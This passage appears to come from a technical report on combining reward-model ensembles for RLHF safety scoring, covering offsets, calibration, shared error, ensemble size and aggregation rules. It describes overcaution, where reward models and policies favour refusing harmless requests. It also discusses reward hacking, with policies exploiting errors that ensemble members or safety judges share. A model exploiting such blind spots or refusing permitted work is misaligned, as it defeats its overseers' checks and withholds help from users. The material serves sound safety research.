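| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Minimum | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 3.0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 1.7 |

C seems to be the response the members agree on most, and it also has the highest minimum. But the members' zero points differ. Subtracting each member's score for B removes the offsets:

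| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Minimum | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.7 |

The members agree completely on A and disagree only on C, which member 2 scores lowest of the three responses. The raw minimum did not show this disagreement because it was always member 3's score, as member 3 had the lowest zero point. A developer using it would in effect have been relying on member 3 alone. The raw median was likewise always member 1's score.

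Offsets shift the mean score of every response to a prompt by the same amount, so they don't change how the mean ranks those responses. They also don't change the exact solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because normalizing the probabilities cancels any constant added to the scores of all responses to a prompt. A developer who uses only the mean to compare responses to the same prompt can therefore ignore offsets, but has to remove them before using the minimum, the median, the spread or a fixed safety cutoff.

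### Removing the offset

Eisenstein and colleagues remove it during training. For each pair, they add a penalty to the loss:

η × (score of the preferred response + score of the other response)², with η = 0.01.

The penalty is zero when the two scores sum to zero. Scores of 1.5 and 0.5 have a penalty of 0.04, while scores of 0.5 and −0.5 have none and predict the same choice. Shifting both scores by the same amount doesn't change the rest of the loss, so even a small η is enough to fix the zero point. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and describes it as a crucial step that developers often overlook.

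With this penalty, though, a positive score doesn't mean that a response is safe. The penalty sets zero midway between the scores of the two responses in a training pair, even if both are harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues found harmful responses among those that annotators chose, and the penalty would push many of them above zero. It also acts only on training prompts, so ensemble members may still have different offsets on new ones.

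Another option is to standardise the scores after training. The developer runs every member on the same held-out responses, then subtracts each member's mean score from its scores and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose one member's held-out scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, and another's have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of 4 from the first member and a score of −0.5 from the second both become 0.5. The held-out set should stay fixed during reinforcement learning. If the developer kept restandardising on the policy's latest responses, a general decline in safety would not show up in the scores.

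Standardisation removes each member's overall offset but not the offsets that vary by prompt. The developer can remove those by subtracting either the member's score for a reference response to the same prompt, as in the example, or its average score for several responses to that prompt from the starting policy. The average is less sensitive to an error in any single score but requires sampling more responses.

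Dividing by the standard deviation can also discard information. The size of a score difference matters, unlike the zero point, because it sets the predicted probability that one response is preferred to another. If a member's score differences are small because its predictions are uncertain, standardisation hides this by giving its scores the same spread as the other members' scores.

Calibration to a common target avoids this by converting every member's score into the same unit. For safety, the unit could be the probability that annotators would label the response safe. Using held-out responses with such labels, the developer fits two numbers, a and b, for each member:

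P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × score + b))).

Suppose one member has a = 1 and b = −1, and another has a = 2 and b = 2. A score of 2.4 from the first and a score of −0.3 from the second both mean an 80% chance that the response is safe, even though the raw scores are 2.7 points apart.

Reward models that learn from labels on individual responses avoid the problem, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, because each label helps fix the zero point. This is another reason to collect safe and unsafe labels, as Meta did. For helpfulness, where a yes-or-no label is less natural, the developer can multiply each member's score differences by a constant that makes its predictions match how often annotators preferred each response, then use a reference response as the zero point. In both cases the fit is reliable only for responses similar to the held-out ones, and reinforcement learning may produce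 very different ones.

### How many members a safety ensemble needs

Offsets can be far larger than real disagreement. Banerjee and colleagues had their ten Gemma heads give scores from 1 to 20 to responses from four parts of RewardBench, a test set for reward models. For each pair of responses, they calculated the variance across the heads of the preferred response's score and of the difference between the two scores. Offsets can't affect the second variance.

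| Test set | Median variance of one score | Median variance of the difference | Mean variance of one score | Mean variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Difficult chat | 4.53 | 0.24 | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 | 4.71 | 0.09 |

The heads' raw scores differ most on safety, where the standard deviation across heads is typically about 2.3 points. Most of this variation comes from offsets that each head adds to both responses in a pair, so it cancels when the head compares them. If the remaining variation is independent and equally large for both responses, the means imply that offsets account for about 86% of the variance on safety and 72% on chat. Without the offsets, the heads disagree more about chat than about safety. A developer who allocated ensemble members or human review by raw variance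 would therefore wrongly put safety ahead of chat.

The design of the heads probably explains the large offsets. Training uses only the difference between two responses' internal representations, so the part of each head that responds to what the representations have in common stays close to its random starting value. Separately trained models could vary more or less than these heads, so it is better to measure one's own ensemble than to reuse these figures.

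The heads in Banerjee and colleagues' ensemble disagree much more about some responses than others, so the developer needs enough members to estimate the spread for each response. If the members' scores are normally distributed, the standard error of the estimated variance is 100% of the true value with three members, 71% with five, 47% with ten and 32% with 20. The scores from three members can therefore be close together by chance even when the training data barely constrain the score.

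The same researchers simulated this problem with known true rewards, using a method that gives less weight to scores with high variance. The risk that the update failed to improve the policy was 3.4% when they ignored uncertainty. It rose to 5.2% when they estimated the variances from three members, so using these poor estimates was worse than ignoring uncertainty. The risk fell to 2.3% with five members, 1.3% with ten and 1.0% with 20, compared with 0.8% when they knew the variances exactly.

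They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using a shared 1-billion-parameter reward model with 5, 10 or 20 heads. The risk with their method was 14.5% to 21.5% with five heads and 4.7% to 7.0% with 20, depending on how far the policy could move. Better variance estimates can't explain all of that improvement, because the risk also fell for ordinary training, which doesn't use the variances. But their method's advantage over ordinary training grew with more heads. At the tightest limit on movement, ordinary training was 2.2 times as risky as their method with five heads and 4.0 times as risky with 20.

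A safety ensemble also has to catch dangerous responses that only a minority of models would flag. Suppose 20% of the models that a training procedure could produce would flag a particular dangerous response. The chance that at least one member flags it is 49% with three members, 67% with five, 89% with ten and 99% with 20. If no model from that procedure would flag it, adding more members trained the same way won't help.

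Five separately trained members are therefore a reasonable minimum for safety, preferably from more than one base model. If the members are heads or adapters, each extra one takes little compute, so 10 to 20 would be better. After removing the offsets, the developer can add members in stages and stop once the estimated spreads on a fixed set of safety responses no longer change much.

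## What disagreement among members shows and what it misses

Once the offsets are gone, a developer with enough members can measure fairly accurately how far their scores are from one another. But the distance that matters for training is between their average score and the response's true quality. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab relate these two distances by splitting each member's error into a part that all members share and a part specific to that member.

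### Shared and individual error

For one response, the score from member j is

score = true quality + c + uⱼ,

where c is the shared error and uⱼ is that member's individual error. Both average zero over the responses that the policy might give to the prompt. The simplest version of the model assumes that all these errors are independent and that the individual errors have equal variance.

Here are two responses with the same average score from a four-member safety ensemble:

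| Response | True safety | Shared error | Individual errors | Members' scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | 2.5 | 0.3, −0.2, 0.1, −0.2 | 0.8, 0.3, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5, −1.0, 0.5, −1.0 | 2.0, −0.5, 1.0, −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.06 |

The mean score for A is 2.5 points too high and the mean for B is exactly right, but a developer who relied on the spread would trust A's score and doubt B's.

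Averaging can't reduce c, because every score contains it. The individual errors partly cancel, and averaging k of them divides their variance by k. Let σ² be the variance of one member's total error and ρ the correlation between two members' errors. The shared part then has variance ρσ², the individual part has variance (1 − ρ)σ², and

variance of the mean's error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k.

Afrin and Shihab measure disagreement as the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean, which is the square of the standard deviation in the table. Subtracting the mean removes both the true quality and c, since every score contains them equally. Only the individual errors are left:

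expected disagreement = (1 − ρ)σ² × (k − 1)/k.

With four members, an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the mean's error has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625, and the expected disagreement is 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375. The two add up to 1, the error variance of a single member. Averaging removes the part of the error that shows up as disagreement and leaves the rest in the score.

The effective number of members is the number of independent members that would give an equally accurate mean:

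effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For the four members, this is 4/2.5 = 1.6. Adding more members at the same correlation gives:

| Members | Variance of the mean's error | Effective number | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 1.6 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.525 | 1.9 | 0.475 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

Even with unlimited members, the mean would still have a variance of 0.5, all of it from shared error. Using 10 or 20 members instead of four gives a better estimate of the spread but makes the mean only slightly more accurate.

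Under this model, if the errors are normally distributed and equally variable for every response, the amount of disagreement on a response does not indicate how wrong its mean score is. This is because the deviations of normal variables from their average are independent of the average. Disagreement can therefore identify bad scores only if some responses are harder to judge than others, and if the members' individual errors grow on the same responses as the error in their mean.

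### What a search can exploit

Best-of-n sampling favours responses that the ensemble overrates. Let v be the variance of the error in the ensemble's mean score. If large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the chance that one response's error exceeds t is at most exp(−t²/2v), and the chance that any of n responses has an error above t is at most n times that. This product falls to 1 when t = √(2v log n), which is roughly how large the biggest error is likely to get. Afrin and Shihab prove that the ensemble overrates the selected response by no more than this on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt.

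For the example above, the bounds are:

| Responses sampled | One member | Four members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.35 | 1.86 | 1.67 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.28 | 2.04 |
| 1,024 | 3.72 | 2.94 | 2.63 |

The bound grows slowly with n, the number of responses, but adding members lowers it only slightly. It is 1.86 both with four members and 16 responses and with unlimited members and 32 responses, so doubling the responses from 16 to 32 cancels the gain from having unlimited members instead of four.

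These are worst-case figures. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of responses, and the average overrating never exceeded 56% of the bound. They also prove that the average gap in true quality between the winner and the best available response is at most twice the bound. In the simulations, this gap reached 12% of that limit at most.

The damage from reinforcement learning may exceed the bound. The proof assumes that errors still average zero and their spread stays within the same limit, however the search proceeds. During training, the policy moves toward responses unlike those the developer used to calibrate the ensemble, and all the members may overrate these responses. The paper explicitly excludes this case from its guarantee.

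### Why the scores cannot reveal shared error

The members gave response A scores of 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3. They would have given the same scores if its true safety had been 0.5 and they had shared no error. Adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves every score unchanged, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish these cases. Adding more members of the same kind would not help, because their scores would have the same ambiguity.

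The developer therefore needs information from outside the ensemble, such as human labels or answers that a program can check. A stronger reward model is a less reliable substitute because it may make the same mistake as the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab propose a test that uses two outside references with independent errors.

Logic can sometimes reveal errors that models share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave language models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and we can detect it without knowing which claim is true.

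After correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers. In the rest, at least one model had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which the check can't distinguish from a correct answer. A developer could try a similar check on language models that judge safety, by asking them separately whether a response is acceptable and whether it is dangerous. It would work less well for an ordinary reward model, which gives only a score. It would also miss a harm that every judge consistently considers acceptable.

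### How reward models behave in practice

Afrin and Shihab measured the effective number for an ensemble of four existing reward models, two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. It was 1.56 on responses from one small policy and 1.49 on responses from another. By the formula, these figures correspond to error correlations of 0.52 and 0.56, so the 0.5 in the worked example is realistic. The figures are uncertain because the researchers used another reward model's scores in place of the truth. Random errors in that model look like shared error, while a mistake it shares with the four members doesn't show up.

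The four-member ensemble's scores were much less inflated than those of a single DeBERTa model, but its choices were only a little better. When the researchers picked the best of 32 responses, using the ensemble reduced the overestimate of the chosen response's quality by 33% for the first policy and 46% for the second. It reduced the shortfall in quality by only 10% and 16%. In a separate test on maths problems with checkable answers, ensembles of five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single members did, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

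An ensemble can detect some of the errors specific to individual members, because the members' rankings diverge as training changes the policy. Eisenstein and colleagues measured this on a summarisation task by pausing reinforcement learning every 2,000 steps, sampling five summaries for each test prompt and having pairs of reward models rank them. The average rank correlation between the models fell as training went on.

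The same study also found errors that the ensemble didn't prevent. The researchers trained policies against individual members and against the mean of five members from separate pretraining runs. They then looked for ways in which the trained policies differed sharply from the preference data, and described five:

| Task | Change after training against the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | About half the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data |
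| Summaries of Reddit posts | Summaries became twice as long |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | The longest passage copied from the post doubled in length |
| Factually accurate news summaries | Summaries became much shorter |
| Factually accurate news summaries | Summaries left out more of the numbers |

Policies trained against individual members developed the same habits, although the share of lists rose to about half with only three of the five members. These habits would have been hard to predict from the preference data, where lists were equally common in preferred and rejected answers and preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones.

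The members agreed less over time even though they shared these habits, probably because the rank correlation compares summaries from the same policy. If all five summaries are too long, the members' shared bias toward length raises every score and has little effect on the ranking. The members can then rank the long summaries differently while all still pushing the policy toward length. A developer who monitors only disagreement during training could therefore see it rise and still miss the shared habits, which are the main problem.

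Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can move the policy toward responses on which all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### How well disagreement predicts error

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether members disagree most where the ensemble is most wrong. They trained one reward model on a large set of human comparisons between summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels sampled from those predictions. The members all started from the same pretrained model but differed in the initial values of the scoring layer and in their samples of the data.

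The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for an ensemble of three and 0.36 for the best ensemble, which had 42 members. At 0.36, disagreement accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error. The set-up also favoured the ensembles, because the labels had no systematic bias relative to the "truth". Human labels may have such a bias, and all the members would learn it.

Gleave and Irving used an ensemble to choose 4,096 comparisons for labelling, picking those on which its members disagreed most. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched how often it was right, but disagreement among its members was a poor guide to which predictions were wrong. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all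 started from the same pretrained model. They tested only summarisation, with models of up to about 1.3 billion parameters.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) later reported a more encouraging result in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*. They found that predictions with lower uncertainty were far more reliable, and that using them led to better-aligned policies. This is compatible with Gleave and Irving's finding, because even a modest correlation between disagreement and error can leave the most contested scores much less accurate than the least contested ones. Disagreement is therefore useful for finding a group of doubtful responses, but much less useful for judging whether any one score is right.

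### Judges from different developers

If a shared pretrained model is the problem, models from different companies should make more independent mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 items, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct.

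The nine judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391, so together the judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Ten human annotators would be equivalent to about four to six independent ones by the same measure.

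Unanimous answers were wrong less often than split ones, but much more often than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent errors. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was wrong on 36.9% of items.

Some of these items are ambiguous, and the judges may have taken the minority view. But the effective number was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed. It was 1.99 on RewardBench, where the judges chose the better of two responses, which is closer to what a reward model does. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering lowered the effective number from 2.18 to 1.94 on the original task.

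Choosing judges from different families hardly helped. The average error correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of judges from different companies. Using only the best judge from each family gave an effective number of judges of 1.93, lower than for the full panel, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

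Gorbett and colleagues found that errors were less correlated between model families than within them, but that this brought little benefit. Using a simple method of reading truth judgements from the models' internal activity, they measured an average error correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two from different families. With a second method, the same-family figure was lower, at 8.4% compared with 8.9%. How often two models are wrong together also depends on how often each is wrong, so pairing a model with a less accurate one from another family can cancel the benefit of less correlated errors.

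Even adding a different type of judge may not expose shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and what it calls decision models grade against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The results don't show whether the cause was shared training, unstated grading conventions or something else.

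*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* warns that treating such judges as independent can make a wrong answer look almost certain. For example, say five judges are each right 90% of the time, half of all responses are safe, and all five call a response safe. The odds that they are right would be 59,049 to 1 if their errors were independent, but 9 to 1 if they always made the same mistakes.

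### Why agreement is not clearance

Suppose two safety models each miss 10% of harmful responses. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same 1% of harmful responses. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%. Both models will classify those responses as safe, so the developer will see no disagreement.

Safety models trained on the same refusal data may well share errors of this kind. Several related results support this inference, but no experiment described here has separated a safety ensemble's shared errors from those of individual members.

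Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that safety classifiers trained on data where refusals were almost always labeled "harmless" often classified harmful responses as safe if they contained refusal wording. Classifiers trained on a wider variety of safe responses made this mistake much less often. If all the members of an ensemble were trained on the skewed data, they would probably miss many of the same harmful responses, even with different random seeds.

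Judges can also agree because they all miss the same category of harm. *aipsy-judge* (2026) tested open models as judges of psychological safety in conversations. Three of them, two Qwen3 models and Phi-4, gave well-formed verdicts but caught only 0% to 2% of the safety failures. An ensemble of these three would have approved almost everything with hardly any disagreement.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) had three leading models grade the severity of AI agents' actions. Their agreement was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and each gave the correct grade more than 85% of the time. But when an attack escalated over several steps, all three graded it two levels too low every time. High overall agreement can therefore hide a complete failure on one type of harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges across 100 harmful behaviours and found no consistent link between their agreement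 on a behaviour and their accuracy.

Reward models can also share a bias towards refusal. Tanwar and Atanasova's safety-only reward models favoured refusals of harmless requests, whatever their seed. Research on policies suggests that the training data are responsible. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that including refusal statements in safety training data made models refuse more harmless requests. Training on explanations alone reduced these false refusals and kept safety about the same. Reward models could plausibly learn a similar bias from such data, but the experiment didn't test them.

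When all the members make the same error, a developer would probably notice overrating more easily than underrating. If they all overrate a harmful type of response, training makes it more common, so people who read the policy's outputs have a chance of finding it. If they all underrate harmless answers on some medical subject, training makes those answers rarer. The outputs on that subject are then mostly refusals, which the ensemble scores highly and unanimously, and reviewers see few examples of what the policy has stopped providing. To find this error, the developer has to write or collect good answers on sensitive subjects and check how the ensemble scores them.

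## Turning several estimates of one score into a single number

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both need one safety score per response, so the developer has to combine the ensemble members' scores into a single number. The choice of rule hardly matters unless the members disagree, and then it can matter a great deal.

Suppose a user asks how burglars get past a common type of door lock, without saying why. The user may be a worried homeowner or a burglar. The policy samples four responses, and three safety models score each one from 0 to 1. The developer has already put the models' scores on a common scale, so differences between them are real disagreements.

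| Response | Mean helpfulness | Safety scores |
|---|---|---|
| A: fully detailed answer | 0.94 | 0.10, 0.12, 0.08 |
| B: detailed explanation | 0.90 | 0.10, 0.55, 0.85 |
| C: general overview | 0.70 | 0.90, 0.88, 0.92 |
| D: bare refusal | 0.10 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 |

All the members score A as unsafe and C and D as safe. Their scores for B disagree, with a standard deviation of 0.31, compared with at most 0.02 for the others.

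### Five rules

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Median | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Minimum | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Mean − 1 × standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

All five rules rank the responses in the same order for safety. They differ on how far B falls below C, and the size of that gap determines whether B's extra helpfulness can make up for it. The variance here is the sum of squared distances from the mean divided by the number of members. Dividing by one less than that number, as many programs do, would raise B's standard deviation to 0.38, so a developer should settle on a convention before choosing a multiplier.

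The mean weights every member equally. If the members are equally reliable and their errors are normal, no other unbiased rule is more accurate. But if one of five members overrates a response by 5 points, the mean still rises by 1 point, and optimisation favours responses with errors like this. The mean also hides disagreement, since B would have scored the same 0.50 if all three members had given it 0.50.

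Using the median means trusting the majority of members. One faulty member can't move the result much, however extreme its score. This can be a drawback for safety, because a danger that lowers the scores of only a minority of members has little effect. B's median would still be 0.55 if its lowest score were 0 instead of 0.10.

Coste and colleagues point out that when the members' minimum is used as the score, optimisation can't exploit an overestimate unless every member shares it. But one member prone to false alarms can determine the result. Under the minimum, B scores 0.10 and A scores 0.08, almost the same, although the members are unanimous about A and divided about B. The minimum also falls as the ensemble grows. If the members' scores vary normally and independently around the same value, the lowest is on average 0.85 standard deviations below that value with three members, 1.16 with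 five and 1.87 with 20. A developer who adds members therefore has to reset any safety cutoff, even though the responses are no more dangerous than before.

The last two rules subtract a penalty for disagreement, and the developer chooses how large it is. The penalty is based on the assumption that scores with more disagreement are more likely to be too high, which is only moderately true in practice. These rules can also lower the combined score when one member's score rises. Three scores of 0.60 have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of zero. If one of them rises to 0.99, the mean rises to 0.73, but the mean minus one standard deviation falls from 0.60 to 0.55.

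Variance and standard deviation have different units, so doubling the scale of the scores doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the variance can't exceed 0.25, so a multiplier of 0.5 can lower a score by at most 0.125. A multiplier that worked on another scale may barely change the result. If the multiplier is too large, the result falls below every member's score. For B, this happens above 4.2 for the variance and 1.3 for the standard deviation.

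None of the five rules corrects a shared error, because it moves all the members' scores in the same direction.

In a cost model, higher scores mean more harm, so a pessimistic estimate is a higher one. The developer takes the maximum instead of the minimum, or adds the penalty instead of subtracting it. If cost is 1 minus the safety score, B's costs are 0.90, 0.45 and 0.15. The maximum gives a pessimistic estimate of 0.90, and the mean plus one standard deviation gives 0.81. A developer who reused code written for safety scores and took the minimum would get 0.15, the most optimistic of the three estimates.

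### Large gains with simulated judges

Coste and colleagues compared the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty in Gao and colleagues' set-up, where a large gold reward model stands in for people. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members. In some runs they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate how often human annotators disagree.

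In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all beat the average single reward model. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the final gold score was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and about 75% higher with noisy ones. Taking the mean still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not. A variance multiplier of 0.5 worked best, though many other values did nearly as well. Ensembles of four or five models did noticeably better than ensembles of three.

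Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum score or penalising variance reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times larger, and performance fell.

The researchers also tracked how much the ensemble members disagreed during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy was trained on the mean, but grew by only about 20% when it was trained with the variance penalty. This fits the idea that a policy trained on the mean moves toward responses that some members overrate.

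In the sample answers, conservative rules reduced rambling but didn't ensure accuracy. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model named the right one but then repeated several times that it was a major hub. The policies trained on the minimum and on the variance penalty wrote more coherent answers, but they put the airport 43 and 70 miles away, when the real distance is about 14 miles.

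### Small differences with human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and compared four rules. They also compared ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed. The policy sampled 64 summaries or 32 dialogue replies, and the ensemble picked one. A larger reward model then judged how often the chosen response beat one from the starting policy. These are the win rates with 3-billion-parameter members:

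| Reward model | Rule | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | – | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | Mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| | Median | 86.7% | 79.0% |
| | Mean − standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| | Minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Five pretraining seeds | Mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| | Median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| | Mean − standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| | Minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

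The mean performed best in every group, by a small margin. Varying the pretraining seed helped under every rule, by 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points on summaries and 0.4 to 1.1 points on dialogue. With the smallest members (220 million parameters), the more conservative rules did slightly better on summaries.

Results were similar with reinforcement learning. With the largest summarisation models and the weakest KL penalty, pretraining-seed ensembles scored 2.37 using the mean, 2.40 using the mean minus one standard deviation and 2.43 using the median, compared with 1.73 for a single model.

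Ensembles did not always prevent overoptimisation. With the smallest dialogue models, halving the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the score from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model. The pretraining-seed ensemble's score also fell, and it fell further with the conservative standard-deviation penalty (from 1.70 to 0.64) than with the mean (from 1.75 to 1.22).

The judge in these tests was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their mistakes. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison for the largest models with PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on that data. Ensembles still beat single models, but PaLM 2's ratings also showed more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning.

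### Why the two studies differ

Part of the difference comes from what each headline figure measures. The 75% gain in Coste and colleagues' study is relative to single models, whose scores had already fallen through overoptimisation. The study also reports win rates against single models, which barely differ between combining rules in best-of-n sampling. With 44-million-parameter proxies and noisy labels, the mean won 57.8% of comparisons, the minimum 58.3% and the variance penalty 58.2%.

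The methods still differ in reinforcement learning. In Coste and colleagues' tests with 7-million-parameter proxies, the win rate was 50.8% for the mean, 57.9% for the minimum and 59.0% for the variance penalty. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, it was 56.2% for the mean and 63.1% for the variance penalty.

The source of the labels is one likely reason. The simulated labels have no systematic bias relative to the gold model, so the members probably share fewer errors, and conservative rules can catch errors that the members don't share. Human preference data can give every member the same bias, such as overrating answers that use lists, and then even the lowest score is inflated.

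The simulated study also gave the policy far more room to exploit errors, because it chose the best of 12,500 responses, which allows a KL divergence of about 8.4, while the other study chose the best of 64, which allows about 3.2. Many of the simulated study's reward models were also much smaller. Both studies varied the size of their reward models and the number of responses sampled, but neither compared simulated labels with human ones, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the labels.

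### A comparison on maths problems

More recently, Afrin and Shihab compared six rules using five reward models in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. They sampled 32 answers from a small language model for each of 120 school maths problems, and a rule succeeded if it picked a correct answer.

| Rule | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Best single member | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
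| Uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Covariance weighting | 13 |

Covariance weighting chooses each member's weight to minimize the variance of the combined error, so members that repeat one another's errors count for less. The developer needs outside evidence of the correct scores to estimate those weights. CARE, a published method, tries to model the influences that several judges share.

No rule was reliably better than the mean. The top three rules each solved one more problem than the mean did, and the 95% interval for that difference runs from −1.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Even a perfect rule could have solved only 44 of the 120 problems, because the other 76 had no correct answer among their 32 candidates. A test this small could easily miss a modest advantage.

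This evidence is also of little use for judging safety, because the experiments measure average quality, which can be high even if the rule occasionally picks a dangerous response. The mean is a sensible default for helpfulness on this evidence, but a developer may still prefer a pessimistic score for safety, since approving a dangerous response can do far more harm than rejecting a harmless one. The size of the penalty depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which none of the three studies measured.

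### Deriving the penalty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are all versions of one formula. They treat the reward for a response as a probability distribution instead of a single number. For an ensemble, this distribution can give each member's score equal probability. They then ask which single number should replace this distribution in training with a KL penalty.

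For a pessimistic answer, imagine an opponent who can shift probability toward the low scores. The opponent wants to lower the average but must pay β times the KL divergence between the new distribution and the original one. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

minimum over Q of [average reward under Q + β × KL(Q‖p)],

where p is the original distribution and Q is the opponent's. The best choice for the opponent is to multiply each score's probability by exp(−score/β) and rescale. Substituting this back gives

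pessimistic reward = −β × log(average of exp(−score/β)).

When β is large, shifting probability costs too much and the result approaches the mean. When β is close to zero, the opponent can put almost all the probability on the lowest score, so the result approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula simplifies exactly to

mean − variance/(2β).

This is the variance penalty with a multiplier of 1/(2β). For other distributions it is an approximation that leaves out terms for skewness and other features of their shape.

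The sign of the penalty depends on how the developer handles uncertainty. Training with a KL penalty multiplies a response's probability by exp(score/β), so it might seem natural to average this multiplier over the members. That gives

β × log(average of exp(score/β)),

which for normal scores is mean **+** variance/(2β). Disagreement then raises the reward. For B with β at 0.1, the members' multipliers are about 2.7, 245 and 4,915. Their average is 1,721, which corresponds to a score of 0.745, because the most favourable member dominates. Hahami and colleagues present both versions, but only the one with the minus sign is pessimistic. For a cost model it is the other way round, and the plus sign gives the cautious estimate.

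For B, the formulas give:

| β | Pessimistic formula | Mean − variance/(2β) | Optimistic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.523 |
| 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.587 |
| 0.1 | 0.209 | 0.025 | 0.745 |
| 0.05 | 0.155 | −0.450 | 0.795 |

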